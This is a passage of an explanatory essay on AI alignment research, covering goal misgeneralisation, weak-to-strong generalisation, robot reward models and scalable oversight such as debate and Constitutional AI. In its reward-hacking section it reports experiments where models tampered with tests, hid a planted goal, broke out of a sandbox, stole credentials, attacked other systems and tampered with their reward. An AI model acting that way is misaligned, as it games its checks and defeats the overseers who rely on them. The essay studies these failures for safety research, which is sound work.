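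The penalty on drift limits the damage but does not rule it out. If the starting policy gives the dangerous answer once in 100,000 times, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence from the starting policy of log 100,000, or about 11.5. A limit of 1 rules out that policy but still allows one that gives the dangerous answer about 12 per cent of the time.

Another option is to be pessimistic about poorly covered behaviour, like the cautious agents in the previous section. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showing that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The pessimistic method still needs comparisons that cover the relevant behaviour.

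### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the CoinRun experiment. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still reached the end skilfully but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

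An ordinary test score can hide the problem by suggesting partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected 59.13 per cent of randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50 per cent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and probably did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

In training, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same rewards, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whichever goal is easier to learn. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, so it could not learn from its rewards whether the colour or the shape mattered. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

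The two goals do not have to match perfectly. In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned rewards. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were worthless.

Changing the training levels helped in these games, but more accurate rewards would not have helped in any of them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the top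 right-hand corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

This means that rating a few well-chosen cases can help more than rating thousands of ordinary ones, but someone has to think of those cases. The CoinRun team knew which two goals to separate because they had designed the game. Nobody can list all the goals that would have earned a general-purpose assistant the same ratings.

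These agents were small networks that learned from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned what a coin is and why a player might want one, so it may find the intended goal easier to learn, but it can still learn the wrong one. Researchers at Anthropic trained a Llama model to exploit the biases of reward models, and the model kept exploiting them in tests unlike its training. It also hid this aim from automated attempts to expose it. Because the researchers planted this goal, the experiment shows that a wrong goal can carry over to new situations, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

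### From cheating on tests to attacking servers

More recent experiments begin with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. The team had described the cheats to some models in their prompts and to others in synthetic documents added to their earlier training.

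In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with four openly available models. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When information about the cheats came only from synthetic documents, two of the four did.

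The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models, with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials on a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 2.5 to 5.5 per cent on three others. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat during training also became slightly misaligned, so cheating does not account for the whole effect. In two other models, the synthetic documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. In one set-up, the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, behaved significantly better after the training than before.

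Anthropic's next study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), used a much more capable model, of the same class as Claude Opus. The researchers trained it on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. They think a real training run might plausibly produce a similar model if developers made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

The model learned to cheat on its training tasks, and this behaviour generalised well beyond them. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the enclosed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological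 weapons when a grader rewarded that.

The spread was limited, however. The model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn rewards beyond the current task. During the attacks, its written reasoning was strongly aimed at satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

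Better checks would have prevented the original cheating, because here the rewards themselves were wrong. The next step is closer to CoinRun, since the model learned a general goal of satisfying graders and applied it to tasks it had never seen. This complicates premise 4, because the model learned the wrong lesson and still extended it very effectively to unrated cases.

Advanced systems will often act where nobody is rating them, but many ordinary tasks contain something that looks like a grader, such as a test suite, a sales target or a customer's approval. The model's good behaviour without a grader may therefore offer only limited reassurance. Qi and colleagues also warn that ordinary behavioural tests give little sign that this model is misaligned. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems.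 This explanation is plausible because the model took part in every simulated version of those incidents, but the simulations don't establish what caused the real ones.

### When the student surpasses the teacher

The best-known evidence against premise 4 comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which reports the experiments Leike described in his 2024 talk. In these experiments, a small language model supervised a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

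They began by training the small model on correct labels. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, including some wrongly, and the large model trained on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they call the strong ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

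If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling 80 per cent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes. The measure is relative, so even with a PGR of 0.6 this student is wrong 28 per cent of the time.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The results varied greatly between tasks:

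| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the best additional method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% even with large gaps; often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; over 40% for some small gaps | Substantial improvement for large students |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%; almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points higher |

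Student models nearly always outperform their supervisors. Burns and colleagues attribute this to abilities the student already has. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, to some extent, whether the code follows the user's instructions, so even flawed labels may be enough to bring out that ability.

The additional methods differed by task. For the language tests, the team rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. For chess, they used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. The chain helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the answers' text, without showing it which answers people had preferred.

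The reward-modelling result made Leike doubt that RLHF would scale. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80, a student with a PGR of 10 per cent, meaning it recovers a tenth of that gap, scores 62. Burns and colleagues list the cause of the poor result as an open question.

Training the student for longer can make it less accurate. With unlimited data and plain training, the student should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, so the PGR would be zero. On reward modelling with a large gap between student and supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points to the PGR, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

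*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this picture with theory and further experiments. It identifies the weak supervisor and the training objective as the main limits, and warns against training too long on weak labels. It also proves that, for one kind of task and under certain assumptions, the student beats the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This could be very useful because developers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. But they would need some reason to believe the assumptions hold, since a student may also disagree with its supervisor because the student is wrong.

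### From easy cases to hard ones

Raters could label only the easy cases, which they can judge reliably, and rely on the model to apply what it learns to the hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalisation. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the supervisor also labels the hard cases and gets many of them wrong.

In his talk, Leike described the extreme version, in which developers collect ordinary human feedback and hope the model has learned human values well enough to apply them everywhere. He had been sceptical of this but thought researchers should test it.

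Leaving out the hard cases removes the raters' mistakes, but it recreates the problem of the coin and the wall, because only the hard questions distinguish correct answers from believable ones. Without them, a model may learn to give believable answers, as it may when reporting events that a rater can't see. The CoinRun results suggest that it could help to add a small share of hard cases whose answers developers have established at great expense, for example by running a long experiment. It is unknown whether 2 per cent would be enough for a language model, and the maze agent needed far more variety than the CoinRun agent did.

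### People are not small models

Burns and colleagues raise the main objection to their own analogy. There was no particular reason for the large model to be good at imitating the small model's mistakes. But language models learn from so much human writing that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. If developers train it on human labels, it may simply learn to give the answer a person would give.

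The pattern of the mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose raters mislabel 30 per cent of programs. If the mistakes are random, most labels for any kind of program are still correct, and the student can learn the right rule. But if the mistakes all come from approving every program with a certain security hole, the labels consistently teach the student that such programs are good.

In the experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues also tried artificial mistakes, and students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate. The confidence method could help even when the mistakes were easy to imitate. But the team accepts that its main results may be too optimistic, because small models' mistakes seem unusually hard for larger models to copy. They suggest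 testing the method on real human mistakes by having children of about eight or nine label the examples.

A second difficulty is that the large model may already have seen the answers. Its pretraining data probably included science questions similar to those in the tests, with good human answers, so the weak labels only had to elicit what it had already learned. Nobody has written down the answers to problems beyond human ability, and if a system worked them out itself, they might be harder to elicit.

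To test this, Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to train models that had been pretrained on images with DINO, a method that uses no labels. These models did significantly better than AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model did not get from human answers. The team calls the experiment a proof of concept. People are very good at recognising objects in photographs, so the result provides little evidence about tasks beyond human ability.

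The experiments also measured only the students' accuracy. Burns and colleagues trained reward models but left training a policy against them to future work. A student with a high PGR might still overrate a few rare answers, and a policy optimised against it could learn to produce those answers.

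## Robots that learn from a reward model instead of a person

Robotics is the closest current test of whether feedback training can work for systems that use several senses and act without a rater. A robot arm receives camera images and the positions of its joints, moves real objects, and needs more practice than people are willing to watch. In several recent systems, a reward model scores the practice instead. The tasks are ordinary, though, and a person in the room could judge most attempts at a glance.

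### From a video to a reward

The reward model is usually a vision-language model like those that judge captions and pictures. It receives an instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and frames from a video of the attempt, then outputs a score. An end-of-episode score grades the whole attempt after it finishes. A progress score estimates how much of the task is complete at each moment. A preference indicates which of two clips, or two moments in one clip, is closer to the goal.

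If a robot opens a drawer and then bumps it shut, a yes-or-no score at the end records a failure, so the robot gets no credit for finding the handle. Progress scores might run 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and then 0, which shows where the attempt went wrong. Preferences between neighbouring moments show whether each step was forward or back, but not how large it was.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of end-of-episode score on simulated tasks: success or failure, a continuous progress value, and a progress grade from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a vision-language model to predict each kind of score, then trained simulated robots on the predictions. Robots trained on either progress score did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, while those trained on predicted success or failure did much worse.

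The true reward in this test was also only success or failure, so a yes-or-no scale is not the problem when the verdicts are right. A likely explanation is that mistaking a near miss for a success is the largest possible error on a two-point scale but only a small one on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues chose five grades because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale. They also found that more accurate reward models produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83.

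### Failures made from successes

Most robot recordings show successes, because people made them to teach robots by example. A reward model trained only on these could learn to give every attempt the top score. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successful recordings into examples of failure in two ways.

The researchers kept the video but changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns 5 if that was the instruction, partial credit if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and 1 if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the alternative instructions, a smaller language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the grades. The researchers also kept the original instruction but cut the video short, so that the pepper never reaches the pot.

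To these they added more than 9,000 attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' real successes and failures. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 45,072 examples. For the test, a person checked each example, and the team kept 2,831 episodes with instructions that did not appear in training. They tested 22 models, including these:

| Reward model | Average error, all datasets | Average error, RoboArena |
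|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

(The error is the distance between the predicted grade and the correct one, on the scale from 1 to 5.)

If the five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. The best model does much better, but it is still typically off by more than half a grade.

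The RoboArena column is a better guide than the overall figure to how well a model judges a robot's own mistakes. RoboArena supplies over a third of the test episodes, but the overall figure weights all 23 datasets equally, and the other 22 contain only successful recordings and synthetic failures made from them. Training on synthetic failures mostly helped the model judge other synthetic failures. When the team trained the smaller model without them, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena fell slightly, to 0.797. RoboArena covers only one type of robot, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model judges natural failures on other types.

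The checking may also have made the test easier, because the team discarded any example where the person checking it disagreed with the proposed grade, and those were probably among the hardest. That person also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for the grade. GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because it helped make the grades.

### Different robots, different views

RoboReward's accuracy varies greatly between robots. The 8-billion-parameter model has an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels. On a set of household tasks from Austin, its error is 1.20, while Gemini 3 Flash's is 0.10 on the same videos. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy also varies. It is the best of all 22 models on one Berkeley dataset but has an error of 1.39 on another.

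Camera position may explain part of this for general-purpose models. GPT-5's published errors average 1.07 on the five datasets filmed from the robot's own viewpoint and 0.72 on the 17 filmed from outside. Gemini 3 Pro's average 1.05 and 0.77. RoboReward's averages are almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.65, perhaps because its training included many videos from the robot's viewpoint. But the datasets also differ in their robots and tasks, so viewpoint may not be the cause.

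A developer cannot tell from the average whether the reward model will judge a new robot's attempts accurately. To find out, they have to collect attempts from that robot and have people grade them.

### Learning on a real arm

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks it had not seen. One was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and the other was to open a drawer. The arm began with a policy trained on recorded demonstrations, and practised each task for 6,000 steps with a reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials:

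| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Training with RoboReward clearly helped the robot, whose successes with the monkey rose from 1 in 20 to 10 in 20. It is less certain that the human reward worked better, because it led to 15 successes in 20, and chance could produce a gap of 5. The person also gave only a yes or no, while the models gave grades, so the rewards differed in more than their source.

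Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, made simple mistakes. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel, and it wrongly described the robot setting the monkey down. OpenAI's human raters had made much the same mistake years earlier, when a simulated hand hovered in front of a ball and appeared to be grasping it, so replacing the rater with a model did not remove the problem of partial observation.

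### Corrections and practice

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) still had people judge success, but used a model to work out which movements contributed to it. Their robot, from the company Physical Intelligence, runs a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It learned to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes.

The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, from many robots and tasks, and then on demonstrations of the task at hand. Next the robot practised. People labelled every attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

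From these labels, the team trained a second network to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for attempts that would fail. The network then scored each stretch of movement by its advantage:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

If the prediction falls from 300 to 220 while the robot takes 50 steps, the advantage is 30, because the robot gained 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the prediction falls only to 290, the advantage is −40. On most tasks, the team marked roughly the best 40 per cent of practice movements as positive and the rest as negative. They also marked every human correction as positive, assuming that operators correct well. They then trained the policy on all the movements, with the mark as an extra input. After training, they gave the policy the positive mark to get the robot's best behaviour.

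| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Gain over demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None | 50% more successes per hour after two rounds |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than twice the successes per hour |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | More than twice the successes per hour |
| Boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round | Twice the successes per hour after two rounds |

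The failure rate fell by about half on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. The final policy succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except varied laundry, which the team tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The policy also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The T-shirt task is the clearest evidence that practice alone can improve the robot, because the gain there didn't come from corrections. The team found corrections hard to provide once the robot was nearly as fast as its operators. People could still label success after they had little left to demonstrate. This is encouraging for feedback training, although a folded shirt is very easy to recognise.

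In a separate test, the team used the method to stop a robot from folding shirts with the collar facing down, and reached 97 per cent success. According to the main text, this result came from reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test. It is therefore unclear how much practice achieved without corrections.

The policy did not change during an attempt. The team collected a batch of data, retrained the model and redeployed it. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this lets developers test each new version independently before it collects more data.

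### Progress read from the clock

Labelling every attempt takes work, so Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, labelled frames by their position in the recording. They sampled eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them from 0 to 1, so that a frame 30 per cent of the way through counted as 30 per cent progress. Using recordings from 24 datasets, they trained three separate versions of Qwen3-VL: one to estimate progress, one to judge whether the task was complete, and one to pick the more advanced of two frames.

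In simulation, the progress version helped most. It raised a robot's success rate from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent for a reward taken directly from the simulator. This small gain could be the result of a lucky training run, because success rates varied by two or three points between test runs and the team trained only one policy with each reward. Adding all three rewards together produced 55.3 per cent, no better than not training. The progress version was also faster, taking about a third of a second for each judgement, while the pairwise version took about seven seconds.

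Using RoboReward's larger model as a progress reward in the same test lowered the success rate to 53.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues had built it to grade finished attempts, and a model that does this well may still be poor at judging progress during an attempt.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used progress scores to choose what to copy. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the robot again, giving extra weight to the highest-scoring attempts and discarding the lowest. Each figure below is a success rate over 60 trials:

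| Task | Before | After, scored by untrained Qwen3-VL | After, scored by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The progress model improved performance on every task, while the untrained model reduced it on two. A bad reward model can therefore reduce performance even when it only selects examples. Wu and colleagues did not test a version in which people chose the attempts, so the results don't show how close the progress model came to human judgement.

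### When progress goes backwards

Labels based on elapsed time assume that later moments in a recording are better than earlier ones. This holds for most successful recordings, but not for one in which a robot opens a drawer and then bumps it shut.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The videos include the robots' own failures, retries and recoveries. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved and when it was undone.

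The three best models judged finished attempts fairly well. Given several attempts at the same task, they scored the most complete one highest at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have picked it less than half the time.

The models were much worse at detecting setbacks. VLAC-Cut, the best of the specialised models using a single camera, detected 27 per cent of them, and only 28 per cent of its reports were correct. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36 per cent when it compared pairs of frames, and about a third of its reports were correct. When it received the frames as a sequence, it detected only 24 per cent, but 74 per cent of its reports were correct. The smaller RoboReward model detected 4 per cent. In one video, a robot told to put books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over. Five of the nine models shown this video lowered their scores, but two gave a higher score at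 the end than before the shelf fell.

Missed setbacks matter more in training than in choosing between finished attempts. A reward model might give +1 for each step forward it detects, −1 for each step back it detects, and 0 otherwise. If it detects 90 per cent of steps forward but only 30 per cent of steps back, a robot that repeatedly opens and closes a drawer receives an average reward of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 per cycle. The robot could get more reward by repeating this cycle than by opening the drawer once. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a fixed reward model increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object, a physical case of over-optimisation.

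Dropped objects were easier to detect than misplaced ones. A cup placed carefully in the wrong spot looks like progress unless the model compares the spot with the instruction. General-purpose models barely detected such errors.

### What the camera misses

Hiding the decisive part of the scene made nearly every model less accurate, and none had a way to flag that the view was insufficient. When a view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress. All five models designed to take several views separately did better with a poor camera view plus two others than with a single good view.

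Extra cameras do not reveal force, heat or damage inside an object. A robot could bruise every peach it packs without marking the skin, and video from any angle would show a neatly packed box. The reward model would score this as a success, so training would favour a grip that bruises fruit if it was faster. The success criteria for π∗0.6's espresso task covered finishing the steps within 200 seconds without spilling coffee or dropping the portafilter, but not how the coffee tasted.

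None of the reward models in these experiments used touch or sound. π∗0.6 had three cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers. Those positions might show that a gripper has closed too far on a soft object, but they do not measure force directly. Liang and colleagues mention one system, TaRL, that estimates progress from tactile maps, which record contact on a touch sensor. A touch sensor would let a reward model distinguish a gentle grip from a hard one, but developers would still have to find out how much pressure causes damage. For peaches, they could cut open a sample, label which ones had bruised, and train the reward model on those labels and the pressure readings. The rater would then need to inspect only some of the fruit, provided that the reward model predicted bruising accurately in the rest.

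### The people who remain

These systems remove less human work than the phrase "learning from a reward model" suggests:

| Human role | π∗0.6 | RoboReward on the real arm | Large Reward Models on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks and defining success | People | People | People |
| Providing demonstrations | People | People | People |
| Scoring practice attempts | People | Reward model | Reward model |
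| Correcting the robot during practice | People, on most tasks | None reported | None reported |
| Resetting the scene | People | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stopping the robot for safety | Not reported, though operators could take over | Not reported | Not reported |

People also made the standards that the reward models learned from. They recorded the successful demonstrations, scored the RoboArena attempts and checked the benchmark.

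The scoring that RoboReward replaced was a small part of the work. Each attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so over 6,000 steps the model saved a person somewhat more than 86 yes-or-no verdicts per task. If someone had to put the monkey back after every attempt, that person could also have given the verdict in a second. A reward model saves much more work when the robot can also reset the scene itself, or when the model scores a large archive of old recordings. Amin and colleagues say their system still depends on people for labels, corrections and resets, and suggest that robots could take over some of the resetting.

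Replacing a person with a reward model is harder where safety is concerned. *Physical AI* recommends that developers report how often people intervened and how many safety incidents occurred, alongside the success rate. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with no interventions is very different from one that reached the same rate because an operator kept stepping in. The review also warns that learned simulations of the world cannot replace physical measurements or independent safety mechanisms.

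### From ten minutes to a working day

There is good evidence that a reward model can do much of the rater's scoring on short tasks with visible results. The robots improved on physical tasks, and some of the reward model's scoring ability carried over to instructions and objects outside the training data. This counts against the broadest version of premise 4, that lessons from rated cases do not reliably extend to unrated ones.

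Longer tasks make it harder to tell which actions caused the outcome. The longest task in the π∗0.6 tests had a limit of ten minutes. The π∗0.6 controller sends 50 commands a second, so one success label for making an espresso in 200 seconds covers up to 10,000 commands. One label for an eight-hour shift would cover 1.44 million. Progress scores could divide the shift into smaller pieces, but current models miss most setbacks, and a robot has many more chances to undo its own work in eight hours than in three minutes. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

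These experiments measured success by standards that people could easily apply, but tasks that people can't judge raise a different problem. If a robot rewires a house and closes up the wall, the last frame shows a tidy wall. A person can't judge from that frame whether the wiring is safe, and neither can a reward model trained on that person's verdicts.

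## Scalable oversight: AI help for the judge

A person who can't tell whether the wiring behind a finished wall is safe could ask another AI system to check the robot's records and point out anything dangerous. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, uses AI in ways like this to keep judgement reliable on tasks that people can't judge alone. Developers can then train a system on the improved judgements in the usual way, so these methods are the main reply to premise 5, that no substitute for the rater conveys the same information.

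### Is checking easier than doing?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Scalable oversight also assumes that AI can make the evaluation easier.

Both assumptions hold for some puzzles. Suppose a delivery company wants a round trip that visits each of 50 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. All known methods of finding such a trip can take exponentially long in the worst case. But anyone can check a proposed trip in a few minutes by ticking off the towns and looking up the roads.

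The advantage disappears if the system reports that no such trip exists. The company then has no trip to check, and confirming the answer could mean solving the whole problem. Leike and colleagues accept that yes-or-no questions are an exception, but argue that checking becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. This works for a "yes", because the trip itself is the explanation, but nobody knows a kind of explanation for a "no" that is always short enough to check. Many safety claims are like the "no". Finding one security hole disproves the claim that a program has none, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

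For today's models, checking an answer does seem easier than producing one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the hard programming and logic problems they were given, but were right 76 to 91 per cent of the time when they judged whether a proposed answer was correct. The comparison somewhat overstates how much easier checking is, because a model that guesses can get about half of its yes-or-no verdicts right but will almost never guess a working program.

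### Recursive reward modelling and amplification

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. People first use ordinary reward modelling to train a model on a task they can judge unaided. That model then helps them judge a harder task, and they train a second model on these assisted judgements. The second model helps them train a third, and so on. The help might be a summary, a relevant fact, or the solution to a smaller problem that the rater has split off.

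Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Rating a novel properly means reading all of it, so AI assistants summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the prose. Most educated people could do any of these tasks, so they could train the assistants. But the tasks have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, training may produce well-written copies of existing books. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could look for gaps.

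Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a closely related method, iterated amplification, in the same year. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies can answer questions that neither could answer alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the new model then help the person in the next round. If the person splits every question into ten and distillation loses nothing, a third-round answer draws on the equivalent of up to 1,000 answers from the original model.

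OpenAI tried this kind of decomposition on whole books in 2021. A model summarised short sections and then summarised the summaries, so a rater could judge the summary of a long passage by reading the summaries it was based on instead of the passage itself.

Mistakes can multiply just as the work does. Suppose each of ten smaller answers has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and one wrong answer spoils the whole. The combined answer is then wrong 18 per cent of the time. If ten answers of that quality are combined in the next round, the result is wrong 87 per cent of the time. Leike and colleagues call the accumulation of errors an important open question, and suggest training some models to find the others' mistakes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people would need tools for looking inside the reward models and agents, in case either had learned to deceive.

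### Debate and critics

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, also in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge who knows less than either decides which model is right, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose one model defends the result of a 1,000-step calculation that contains a mistake. The judge doesn't have time to check every step, but can find the mistake if the other model points to step 614. In principle, this lets a judge settle much harder questions than an unaided one could. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the central theoretical result, which is that a judge limited to a modest amount of computing (polynomial time) can answer any question in the class PSPACE if both sides play optimally. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, including many for which nobody knows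 a short proof that a judge could check directly. But real models don't play optimally, because they miss many flaws.

A critic is simpler because one model points out flaws in another's answer, and nobody has to defend the opposite view. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

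Researchers have tested debate on images as well as text. In the 2018 experiments, a judge who could see very little of a picture classified it more accurately when debaters revealed information about it. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used weaker models as judges, included questions that combined text and images. Debate suits pictures well because a debater can point to a region and the judge can look at it. Neither study involved a robot or a signal that people can't see, such as force.

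### Letting an AI judge alone

A person still gives the verdict in all of these methods, whereas with AI feedback a model does. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It starts from a written list of principles, called the constitution.

The model first answers requests, including harmful ones. It then criticises each answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In the original work, AI choices replaced human ones for harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

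An AI judge directly addresses the shortage of raters because it can compare millions of answers. It also changes where the information behind the feedback comes from. A principle such as "prefer the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime" gives very little guidance on any particular case, so the judge has to rely on what it learned about crime in pretraining. People choose the principles but see few of the judge's decisions.

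Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that strong models used as judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time. But the models also favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn the same biases.

### Does debate produce better rewards?

In the first two studies with human judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help the judges answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding the text from the judge. With the text hidden, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate could beat consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate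 as a result.

Debate helped less when the judge could read the text, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by quoting the right passage. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on mathematics, programming and logic. Some of these studies also made consultancy look worse by forcing the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. Their judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a strong model proposed the answer and argued for it, another copy acted as critic but could agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the strong model chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check.

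They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge who approves everything does badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict:

| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
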